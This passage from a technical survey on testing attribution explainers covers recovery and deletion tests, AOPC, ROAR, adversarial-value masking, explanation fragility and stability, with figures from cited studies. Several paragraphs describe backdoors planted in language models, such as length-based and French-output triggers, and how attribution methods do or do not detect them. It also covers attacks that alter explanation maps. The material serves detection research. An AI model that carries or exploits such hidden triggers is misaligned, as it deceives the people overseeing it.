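is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Then $I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$ is 1 only when $x = N$. A pixel has the colour $(R,G,B)$ exactly when

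$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big) = 1 .$$

Later layers count the matching pixels. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it. By design, every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally, so a correct map should highlight all the patches evenly and leave the background blank.

Zhang and colleagues scored each map with $F_1$, which combines the share of the attribution that is correct with the share of the correct region that the map covers, and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline and passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey. This is probably because its formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for every background pixel when the baseline is the true background, just as it is for untouched pixels when the baseline is the clean original.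 With a black baseline, the factor is slightly different from zero in the background, so those pixels can receive attribution too. Occlusion also passed only with the true background colour.

LIME's result depended on how the researchers divided the image into segments. It failed with one common segmentation algorithm and passed with two others, but it met a stricter threshold of 0.6 only with SAM, a large neural network for segmentation. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused evidence for the answer with evidence against it. That would be a serious fault in explaining an attack that removes evidence for the original class.

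Zhang and colleagues describe their test as a sanity check. An explainer that fails on one suitable network cannot be faithful for every network of that kind, but one that passes may still fail on others. They acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. It also has no transformer layers, and the pixels of a real object rarely all matter equally.

### From planted causes to ordinary attacks

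Finding a planted trigger is weak evidence that an explainer will work on an ordinary attack. A typical trigger is compact, strong and largely independent of the rest of the image, but an ordinary perturbation may have none of these properties. All three help an explainer that doesn't have the clean original image.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors* finds that, on clean images, networks use some features that are decisive by themselves and others that depend on context. It argues that evaluations based on BadNet-style triggers test only the first kind. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which asked entrants to identify planted triggers, acknowledges that not all real faults resemble these triggers and calls such a benchmark "a basic sanity check".

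The available results also suggest that a method's success in one test does not carry over to another. LIME's boxes restored the correct label in 60% to 98% of cases on the single-trigger versions of VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. In the one-segment experiment of Hoedt and colleagues, which included the same three architectures, LIME missed the altered segment in most cases. The comparison is imperfect because Hoedt and colleagues required the altered segment to rank first, whereas a large box can pass a recovery test without locating the trigger precisely.

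*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) planted a trigger to test methods that trace a language model's behaviour to its training examples. The trigger worked only in prompts that met a further condition, and the training data also contained examples with an inactive trigger. One method, which selects training examples by their similarity inside the model, picked out these harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did, so it had detected the trigger but not the condition that activated it. To test the best method, the researchers removed the top 10% of the examples it selected, which reduced the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

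A planted trigger can be a property of the whole input rather than a part of it. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes language models that respond to the length of a text. No single word is the trigger, so an attribution map can only highlight the words around the critical length. Inside a model, features that are consequences of the trigger can also receive high scores. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with a planted trigger for answering in French. In late layers, some features received high attribution because they help produce French output, but changing them did not control the backdoor.

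An experiment on a single network could measure how far success at finding planted triggers carries over to ordinary adversarial attacks. A researcher would train the network to respond to a trigger, add the trigger to some test images, and attack unmarked copies of the same images, limiting each attack to the area the trigger would cover. They would use the same explainer, segments and recovery test for both sets. Any difference in the recovery rate would then come from the kind of cause, not from the network or the measure.

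## Removing the highlighted region to test a claim about cause

A recovery test puts clean pixels back, so it needs the clean original. Someone who finds a suspicious image usually has only that image. They can still run a deletion test by replacing the region highlighted by an explainer with grey, blur or noise and measuring how far the model's score moves. The test treats an attribution map as a prediction about an intervention: if the highlighted pixels mattered, removing them should lower the score.

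### The area over the perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test its usual form. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ordered the squares from most to least important according to a map, and replaced them with random noise one after another. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original image, $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ replacements, and $f$ the score of the class that the network predicted for the original. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is

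$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Big\rangle ,$$

where $L$ is the number of squares replaced and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A square that lowers the score early also counts in every later term, so AOPC is large when a map puts the decisive squares first.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and compared three kinds of map with a random order on three sets of 5,040 photographs. The best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. With the same network, the plain gradient did worse than a random order on one set but clearly better on another, at least for the first squares. Samek and colleagues suspect the set where it did worse was too unlike the network's training images for the gradient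 to mean much.

They chose not to compare heatmaps with the outlines of objects. "A heatmap is not a segmentation mask", they write, because the context or even the absence of something can decide a classification. They replaced regions with random noise because they consider a region relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. An attacker instead moves each pixel in one carefully chosen direction, so a region can be important to an attack but unimportant in a deletion test, or the reverse.

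In the four-segment example, the attacked image scores 1.5, and greying segments A, B, C and D lowers the score by 1, 1, 0.5 and 2.5 respectively. The attacker changed A, B and C but not D.

| Order of greying | Score after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 segments | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| D, A, B, C | 1.5, −1, −2, −3, −3.5 | 3.1 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −3.5 | 2.1 |
| Average over all orders | 1.5, 0.25, −1, −2.25, −3.5 | 2.5 |

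In the first row, the drops are 0, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, with a mean of 3.1. An explainer that lists the three altered segments first scores 2.1, which is worse than a random order. If the experimenter replaced segments with their clean content instead of grey, that same order would score 3.0 and the order that starts with D would score 2.1. A deletion test with grey filling therefore cannot replace a recovery test.

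### Masked images and the training distribution

The best-known objection to deletion tests is that the score may fall because the masked image is strange, not because it has lost important content. A photograph with a hundred squares of noise in it resembles nothing in the training data. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues examine the standard reply, a 2019 procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain). The experimenter removes the top-ranked features from every image in the dataset, retrains the network on the masked images, and measures its accuracy. Masked images are then part of the training data, and a good explainer should leave the new network little to learn from.

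By this standard, many popular explainers did no better than random. Cai and colleagues attribute much of this result to features with negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first, so features that count against the predicted class stay in the image. These can still carry a lot of information about the object, which the new network learns to use. In one example with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues removed 90% of the features by absolute size, including strong negative ones. Accuracy after retraining then fell to 6% below that for random removal, as expected of a good explainer.

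A negative score need not be an error in the explanation. Suppose a network chooses between "wolf spider" and "tarantula", and a patch raises the "wolf spider" logit by 1 and the "tarantula" logit by 3. With the patch, the logits are 3 and 2, and "wolf spider" has a probability of 0.73. Without it, they are 2 and −1, and the probability is 0.95. Deleting the patch lowers the logit of "wolf spider" but raises its probability, so a deletion test can give opposite results depending on whether it records the logit or the probability.

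Retraining has a more basic drawback for explaining an attack, because the attack fooled one particular network and a network with new weights may not make the same error. Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer, which is about 100 times faster than full retraining. This leaves most of the original network unchanged, but the last layer turns the features into a label, so retraining it still changes part of the computation that led to the error.

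### How the filling decides which explainer wins

Ju and colleagues raise a different objection, that a deletion test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful. The test measures the importance of some words or pixels by changing them and recording what happens to the output, as many explainers do. If it deletes a single word, it is identical to leave-one-out, an explainer that scores each word by the effect of deleting it.

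They demonstrated this with a language model trained to tell positive from negative sentences, which was right 86.4% of the time. They compared three explainers:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word.
- Marg replaces a word with others that a language model considers likely in its place, and averages over them.
- HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing all the other words with a padding symbol and checking how clearly the model still decides.

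They tested the explainers by changing 20% of the words in each sentence. Their AOPC is simpler than the original formula because it records the drop in probability after a fixed share of the words is changed, without averaging over the earlier steps. AUC is the area under the curve of probability as more words change. The arrows show whether higher or lower values are better.

| Explainer | Deleting top words: AOPC ↑ | AUC ↓ | Replacing top words: AOPC ↑ | AUC ↓ | Padding unimportant words: AOPC ↑ | AUC ↑ |
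|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | 0.391 | 0.617 | 0.928 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | 0.978 | 0.984 |

Each explainer does best on the test that works the same way as the explainer. Leave-one-out does best when the test deletes words, and Marg does best when the test replaces them with likely alternatives. HEDGE comes last on both of these tests, but first when the test pads the unimportant words.

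Deleting and replacing both remove the important words, so the winner changes between them only because of what fills the gap. The third reversal involves padding the unimportant words, which keeps the important ones and tests whether they are enough. HEDGE therefore wins on a test of sufficiency, while the other two win on tests of necessity.

Ju and colleagues advise against using such tests to rank explainers at all. Their results support this advice when the explainers being compared themselves mask or replace parts of the input. The results give weaker support for ruling out comparisons between an explainer and a random map, because a random map involves no filling that could favour it.

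### Adversarial values as a filling

If every filling introduces some bias, one can try to measure the bias and choose a filling that has little of it. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, do this with a filling taken from an adversarial attack. AIM stands for Adversarial Information Masking, and it works as follows:

1. An attack of ten steps turns the clean input $x$ into an adversarial counterpart $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$. Its strength is set so that the model's accuracy on fully attacked inputs is about what guessing would achieve.
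2. An explainer ranks the features of the clean input.
3. The experimenter copies adversarial values into the top-ranked features only, which gives $x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x^{\mathrm{adv}}$, where $M$ is 1 at the selected features.
4. The experimenter does the same for the bottom-ranked features and compares the two losses of accuracy.

This is close to the label-flip test that Praher and colleagues ran on audio, though it uses accuracy over many inputs. The main difference is that the explainer is run on the clean input in AIM and on the attacked one in the label-flip test.

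The main score is the area between the two accuracy curves,

$$\mathrm{ABC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(x^{L}_k)-\mathrm{Acc}(x^{M}_k)}{\mathrm{Acc}(x)-\mathrm{Acc}(x_{\text{all}})} ,$$

where $x^{M}_k$ has its most important features replaced, $x^{L}_k$ its least important ones, and $x_{\text{all}}$ all of them. For a random ranking, "most important" and "least important" mean nothing, so the score should be zero. Any other value is a bias of the filling. Hsieh and colleagues ran this check on photographs and brain scans, on audio, and on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity. They compared the adversarial values with zeros and with interpolation from neighbouring values. The table gives the mean ABC of a random ranking.

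| Input | Adversarial values | Interpolation | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.000 | 0.022 | −0.001 |
| Audio waveforms | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Audio spectrograms | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| EEG channels | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.046 |
| EEG time windows | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.126 |
| EEG frequencies | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.069 |

The adversarial values had almost no bias anywhere. Zeros were just as good on images and audio but not on EEG, and interpolation was at its worst on spectrograms.

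A filling can pass this check and still make a one-sided measure such as AOPC hard to interpret. Hsieh and colleagues also report how much accuracy falls when only the most important features are replaced, as a share of the loss from replacing everything. On images with zero filling, Grad-CAM scored 0.762 and a random ranking scored 0.763, because zeros reduce accuracy so much wherever they are placed that the choice of pixels hardly affects the score. With adversarial values, Grad-CAM scored 0.724 and the random ranking 0.527.

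The filling also changed which explainer did best. In all six rows of the table, the best explainer with adversarial values was different from the best with zeros and the best with interpolation. Some of the differences in score are negligible. On images, the best explainer under AIM had an ABC of 0.538 and Grad-CAM had 0.533, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across datasets and networks. But on spectrograms, the plain gradient scored 0.657 with interpolation and 0.003 with adversarial values.

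Hsieh and colleagues then checked whether explainers rank in the same order when the test removes the least important features instead of the most important ones. Adversarial values gave the most consistent order in 30 of 48 combinations of dataset, model and feature type, against 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. But on ImageNet, interpolation was more consistent for all three networks. With zeros, the two orders on ImageNet were negatively correlated, at −0.31 to −0.62, so explainers that ranked high in one test tended to rank low in the other. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency does not prove a lack of bias.

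The plain gradient's collapse on spectrograms suggests that the objection of Ju and colleagues applies to AIM too. The attack moves each feature in whichever direction raises the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If every feature moves by about $\epsilon$, replacing a set $\Phi$ of features raises the loss, to a first approximation, by

$$\epsilon\sum_{i\in\Phi}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

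Ranking features by the absolute size of the gradient therefore works best for this test. A ranking that keeps the signs puts large positive slopes at the top and large negative ones at the bottom. The attack exploits both equally, so the two accuracy curves coincide. When Hsieh and colleagues dropped the signs, the gradient's score on spectrograms rose from 0.003 to 0.427, close to the best in the study. They take this as a sign that absolute values better capture the model's sensitivity in this setting. The rise would also be expected because the test uses the same arithmetic as gradient-based explainers.

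The study covers convolutional networks only. Hsieh and colleagues name transformers, language models and inputs with known relevant features as work still to do.

### Edited photographs and three control maps

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) applied a deletion test to a problem faced by online marketplaces, which grant refunds based on customers' photographs. Anyone can now fake these photographs with an image generator, and a platform that rejects one may have to justify the decision on appeal. The researchers therefore built a detector of AI-generated images and asked whether an attribution map could serve as evidence for its classifications.

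The researchers' first detector was nearly perfect because the real photographs were stored in one file format and the generated ones in another, and the network had learned to tell the formats apart. The researchers re-encoded the generated images to match the real ones and trained again. This time the detector learned to recognise the re-encoding, and it missed most generated images in their original format. The researchers then gave both classes the same final encoding, which led to the detector they selected.

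The test of the explanations used 368 photographs that AI tools had edited by inserting an object or repainting a region. A mask for each photograph shows which region the tool was supposed to change. The selected detector recognised 142 of the 368 edits, and the detector from the first repair recognised 19.

Kuturin and colleagues used a causal test to decide whether to accept a map. Deleting the region it highlights had to lower the detector's score by more than deleting the region a control map highlights, and the 95% confidence interval of the difference had to lie above zero. The three control maps, which don't depend on the detector, were random values, a blob at the centre of the image, and an outline of the edges in the picture. They compared 17 maps, including the blob and the edge map, with the random map on 200 edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones, always filling the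 deleted region with blur.

They also measured each map's overlap with the mask by average precision. A map scores 1 if it ranks every pixel in the mask above every pixel outside it, and a random ranking scores roughly the fraction of the image that the mask covers. The table shows some of the results for the selected detector.

| Map | AOPC advantage over random, edited photographs | 95% interval | AOPC advantage, generated photographs | Overlap with the edit |
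|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | +0.176 | 0.139 to 0.220 | +0.113 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout | +0.159 | 0.126 to 0.197 | +0.078 | 0.360 |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | 0.124 to 0.193 | +0.059 | 0.466 |
| Pool decomposition | +0.045 | 0.019 to 0.073 | +0.052 | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.006 | −0.034 to 0.053 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Centre blob | +0.037 | −0.055 to 0.098 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map | +0.015 | −0.009 to 0.040 | −0.037 | 0.380 |
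| Random | | | | 0.170 |

Attention rollout uses a transformer's attention weights to estimate how much each image patch feeds into the output. The researchers also used two methods of their own. The region ensemble combines three maps based on image regions, and pool decomposition splits the network's summary of the image into contributions from its patches.

The deletion test and the overlap score disagree. Occlusion passed the deletion test by a clear margin but overlapped poorly with the edits. The centre blob, which does not depend on the detector or the photograph, had almost the highest overlap but did not pass. It overlaps well because many edits are near the middle of the picture, and large edits nearly always include the middle. Its overlap was 0.925 on the eight largest edits and 0.290 on the 58 classed as small. Pool decomposition passed although it matched the edits less well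 than random values did.

Twelve of the 17 maps passed on edited photographs. The five that failed were the two controls and three variants of Grad-CAM, so 12 of the 15 actual explainers passed. Some of the passes are less convincing than others. Pool decomposition's estimated advantage over random was +0.045, only slightly larger than the blob's +0.037, and its interval excludes zero mainly because its results vary less from photograph to photograph. A direct comparison with the blob might not have favoured it.

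Occlusion had another advantage because it scores a patch by blurring it, and the test also uses blurring. This is the circularity that Ju and colleagues describe, and Kuturin and colleagues acknowledge it. It cannot explain all the passes, though, because attention rollout blurs nothing and came close to occlusion.

On the detector from the first repair, no map beat the random one on edited photographs. That detector called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and its score barely reacted to them. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of explainers depends on the detector as much as on the explainers. If a model hardly responds to anything in the image, deleting any region will barely change its score, so the failure of every map is little evidence about the quality of the maps.

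When they also changed the filling on this detector from blur to the image's mean colour, the advantage over random went from negative to positive for all three region-based methods in the comparison. It rose from −0.755 to +2.359 for the method that blurs one region at a time, from −0.835 to +1.798 for the region ensemble, and from −1.055 to +0.781 for a method that searches for one compact region. These reversals are weak evidence, because all six intervals include zero and a handful of photographs produced most of the apparent gain. The first method's advantage averaged +2.359 but was −0.077 in the median photograph, and the method beat the random map on only 53 of 120 photographs. The researchers did not repeat the comparison on the selected detector, so it is unknown whether occlusion's +0.176 would hold with a different filling.

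### What the edits can and cannot serve as an answer key for

One reason overlap with the mask is a doubtful standard here is that the tools also changed parts of the photograph outside the mask, the region they were supposed to edit. Kuturin and colleagues compared each edited photograph with its original background and found that a median of 17.5% of the changed area lay outside the mask. The share was 34.5% for the tool that inserted objects and about 1% or less for the two that repainted regions. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change lay outside the mask than inside. A map that highlights the surroundings of an inserted object may therefore be marking real traces of the edit.

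The other reason is that these photographs are not adversarial examples. People make such edits to deceive other people, and no one optimised them against the detector, so an edit, unlike a successful attack, may not have changed the prediction. The selected detector reacted to only 75 of the 200 edits in the main comparison. In the other 125, the edit did not produce the verdict "fake", so a map that doesn't highlight it might be right.

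For the same reason, most of the deletion results don't explain successful detections. They show that the maps highlight regions that raise the detector's score, including in photographs where the score stayed too low for an alarm. The dataset includes the original background of every edit, so one could restore the highlighted region instead of blurring it, using only the edits that the detector recognised. That test would be much closer to the recovery tests on planted triggers.

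The fully generated photographs have no edited region, so an overlap score is impossible, but a deletion test still works. Eight of the 17 maps passed it. The centre blob did significantly worse than random on this test, so the middle of a generated picture contributed less to the verdict than an arbitrary region of the same size. Evidence of generation seems to be spread through the texture of the whole image, much as a small adversarial perturbation is.

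### Masking as a way to detect attacks

Masking also has an older use in defending classifiers. In *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019) proposed that an attack concentrates the evidence for the wrong label in a few pixels. If so, masking the pixels with the highest attribution scores should change the label of an attacked image but not that of a clean one. They ranked pixels by integrated gradients, masked the top-ranked ones step by step until the label changed, and flagged the image as suspicious if the change came early.

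On ImageNet photographs, masking the top 0.4% of pixels changed the label of 33% of the clean images. It changed the label of 71% to 76% of images attacked with methods that alter all pixels within a fixed limit, and of 95% to 97% of images attacked with DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner method, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. Localised attacks were the easiest to detect. A patch with a picture of a banana fooled the network on 347 of 1,000 photographs, and masking changed the label in 99.71% of these cases. In the examples shown, most of the masked pixels lay on the patch.

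The results for patches support the claim that the explainer found the cause, at least roughly. The results for the other attacks may have a simpler explanation. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just across the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance may change the label again. This would also explain why DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner images were more fragile than the rest. Comparing the removal of highlighted pixels with the removal of random ones would have separated the two explanations, but the study only compares attacked images with clean ones.

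The method also assumes that if masking some of the top pixels changes the label, masking all of them does too. Real networks can violate this assumption, since Kelly and Chockler found a photograph whose label switched from "ladybug" to "eft" and back as pixels were added. As a defence, the method would raise a false alarm for a third of the clean ImageNet photographs at the setting above. Jha and colleagues also say that it is not fool-proof, since an attacker could target the attribution map as well as the label.

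### The claim that a passed test supports

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* divides such tests into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts as support for the explanation, and how to combine the results. It sorts eight common measures by the claim they test. AOPC is one of those that test dependence, the claim that altering the highlighted features should change the model's score. Other measures test whether the highlighted features alone are enough to support the prediction, or whether the importance scores predict the size of each change.

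For occlusion and the selected detector, the three choices lead to the rather narrow claim that, on average over these edited photographs, blurring the regions that occlusion ranks highest lowers the detector's score more than blurring random regions does. The claim includes the filling, the control and the average because the result might change with any of them. It does not cover whether those regions were edited, because a region can pass the test without having been altered, as D would in the four-segment example. Kuturin and colleagues are similarly careful and recommend their region ensemble to moderators as "a localiser, not an explanation".

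Kuturin and colleagues call their rule necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. However, the rule isn't necessary if a cause is present twice, because a map that correctly highlights only one of the duplicates would fail it.

For someone who has to defend a decision about one photograph, the most serious limitation is that the test averages over many images. A method can beat a random map on average over 200 images and still be wrong about that photograph. The solution is to run the test on that photograph alone. The tester removes the highlighted region, then separately removes each of several hundred random regions of the same size and shape, and counts how many lower the score at least as much. If almost none do, both with blur and with at least one other way of filling the removed area, the prediction for this photograph depends unusually strongly on the highlighted region.

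## Telling a faulty explanation from a model whose reasoning changed

An explainer may highlight one region of a photograph and a different region of a copy that looks the same and gets the same label. Either the explainer is unreliable, or the model reached the same label in a different way and the new explanation correctly reflects that difference.

### The case against the explainer

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if someone can find such a copy. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's activity back to differences from a reference input. They used 512 photographs that a small image network classified correctly, and changed each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. After random changes of this size, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000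 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000. Changes optimised to alter the map had a larger effect. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the emphasis to a cloud above the truck, while the label remained correct.

The 30% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 pixel image would share only about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape, so the optimised changes are stronger evidence of fragility.

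Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, altered photographs so that their explanation maps closely resembled a chosen map. For instance, they made the map for a photograph of a dog resemble the map for a photograph of a cat. They tested six explainers on VGG16, with 100 images each. No label changed, and the median change in the network's whole list of class outputs was on the order of 0.001.

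*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, lists such cases among the failure modes of explanation methods. The argument is that if two inputs and their outputs are practically the same, the reasons for the outputs should be the same. If the explanations differ, a change that nobody can see could misdirect a doctor who chooses a biopsy site from an attribution map.

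### The case for a change in the model

Ju and colleagues reject this inference. A classifier reduces a long computation to one of a few labels, so very different computations can produce the same label. With two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time. Imperceptible changes to the input can flip a label, so they can plausibly also alter the computation without flipping it. If they do, a faithful explanation should change as well.

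To demonstrate this without relying on explainers, whose reliability was in dispute, Ju and colleagues built a sentiment classifier with two stages. The first stage selects about 20% of the words in a sentence, and the second decides from those words alone, so the selection shows what information reached the decision. They then replaced some words with near-synonyms, kept only versions with the same predicted label, and searched for those whose selection differed most from the original sentence's.

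With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version whose selected words included none of those originally selected, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, 50.5% did. An explainer that correctly reported the selected words would look fragile on these sentences. The experiment shows that such changes can happen, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because it searched for the worst cases and ordinary classifiers have no separate selection stage.

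Ghorbani and colleagues largely accept this point. They write that the gradient correctly captures "the infinitesimal sensitivity at the two inputs", and that the maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Baniecki and Biecek repeat this claim.

### Correct slopes and misleading explanations

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the network's part in this geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any input is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. For a network with smooth units, they prove that

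$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,p_0),$$

where $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature nearby, and $d$ is the distance between the two inputs along the surface.

But a correct slope can be a poor explanation, as with the flat slope that integrated gradients was designed to handle. A rapidly changing slope causes a similar problem. For the function $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ near $x=1$, the slope swings between 11 and −9 within a step of about 0.003. Removing $x$ by setting it to 0 lowers $f$ by between 0.98 and 1.02 from any point in that step, so neither 11 nor −9 is a reasonable estimate of what $x$ contributes.

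A measure called infidelity expresses this difference. As *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* sets out, it treats the scores $\phi$ as predictions of how much the model's output $s$ will fall when someone subtracts a change $I$ from the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

In the example, the infidelity of the gradient is close to zero for very small $I$. For $I = 1$, which removes $x$ almost completely, the gradient predicts a fall of 11 at one point and a rise of 9 at the next, but the actual fall is about 1. The squared error is about 100 at both points, so the explanation was as bad before the change as after it, and the instability only revealed the problem.

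*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that if an explanation varies much more than the model does among nearby inputs, its worst infidelity in that neighbourhood cannot be small. This is a better argument against unstable explainers than instability alone, because it compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. It also shows that the two sides first need to agree on the size and kind of interventions whose effects the explanation should predict.

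### Evidence from inside the model

The easiest case is when neither the input nor the model has changed, because any difference between explanations then comes from the explainer. LIME and some versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so their scores can vary from run to run. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 records from four tabular datasets. They measured how many of the top-ranked features had clearly separate score distributions. With a random-forest model, SHAP's ranking was at least as stable as LIME's for 74% to 100% of the records, depending on the dataset. It therefore makes sense to rerun the explainer on the original input before attributing a changed explanation to an altered input.

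Another clear case is one where the input changes but the computation demonstrably does not. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built two networks for recognising handwritten digits. The second receives the same images with a constant $m$ added to the pixel values, and its first layer has adjusted biases that cancel the shift:

$$w^{\top}(x+m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b .$$

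Every unit in the two networks therefore has the same activity, and the outputs are identical. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks. But gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks, which no change in the model's reasoning can explain.

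The integrated gradients maps changed because a baseline of zeros represents a different image in each network. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) in the first network and from −1 to 0 in the second, so zeros are a black image for the first and a white image for the second. When both networks were given a black baseline, the maps were identical.

In most disputed cases, the model's internal activity changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. In their toy example, a two-layer network gives a point and its slightly altered copies the same label, but its internal activity for some copies resembles its activity for the other class. They propose dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the network's internal activity.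 A high ratio means the explanation changed proportionally much more than the internal activity did.

This ratio penalises unjustified changes in an explanation, but not an explanation that stays the same when it should change. An explainer that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect score of 0, however much the model's reasoning changed. A change in internal activity may have no effect on the output, so it doesn't by itself justify a new map.

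A tester could distinguish the two by removing regions from both images. Suppose the explainer highlights region P in the original and region Q in the altered copy. The tester removes P and Q separately from each image, using the same filling. If P matters more in the original and Q matters more in the copy, the change in explanation is accurate. If P matters more in both, the second map is misleading. To confirm that the difference lies in the model's internal computation, the tester can transfer the activity for each region from one image's run to the other's and check whether the effects of removal change accordingly.

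### Stability as a goal

Recent papers disagree about how much stability should count in an explanation's favour. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes stability under small, non-adversarial changes an axiom of reliable explanation, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones. But *φ-Table* (2025) notes that smoothing or robust training can make explanations less sensitive without preserving their faithfulness. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that minimising sensitivity alone produces a constant, trivial explanation, though it also cites conditions under which smoothing improves faithfulness.

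Combining robustness ($R$) and fidelity ($F$) in one score can hide this problem. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures them separately but then adds them as $T = \alpha R + \beta F$, where the weights sum to 1. A constant map has $R=1$, so with equal weights it would receive half the maximum score even if its fidelity were zero. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* supports keeping fidelity separate. In its experiments, one training method made models more robust to a misleading shortcut but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations.

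Methods that stabilise an explanation can also change what it explains. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original explanation maps of manipulated images by replacing the network's rectifiers with smoother units before computing the explanation. The recovered map may be more useful, but it describes the smoothed network, not the one that made the prediction. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its stabilising method slightly lowered some explainers' scores on standard faithfulness measures but raised them on measures designed to be robust.

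Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train the model so that its most important features keep their ranking. The explanation can then be both stable and faithful, but it describes a different model. This is sensible for building a new system but does not explain an error an existing one has already made. Ju and colleagues similarly recommend testing explainers on models hardened against attacks and on high-confidence predictions, because the model's reasoning is then less likely to change.

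### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett (2024) reverse the stability test in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They argue that if a small change to a text changes a model's answer, the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They call the size of the change in the explanation adversarial sensitivity.

They attacked two language models, BERT and the smaller DistilBERT, after training them to classify film-review sentences, news articles and tweets. One attack replaced words with similar ones, another altered characters, and the third changed details such as names, places and numbers. They kept only attacks that gave the new label a probability of at least 70%. For each successful attack, they ranked the words by importance before and after and computed

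$$d = 1 - \frac{\tau + 1}{2},$$

where $\tau$ is a rank correlation adapted to lists that do not contain exactly the same words. The distance is 0 if the ranking stays the same and 1 if it is completely reversed.

The table gives the mean distances for BERT on film reviews. The last column gives the fall in probability in a deletion test.

| Explainer | Words replaced | Characters altered | Names or numbers changed | Fall after removing top words |
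|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

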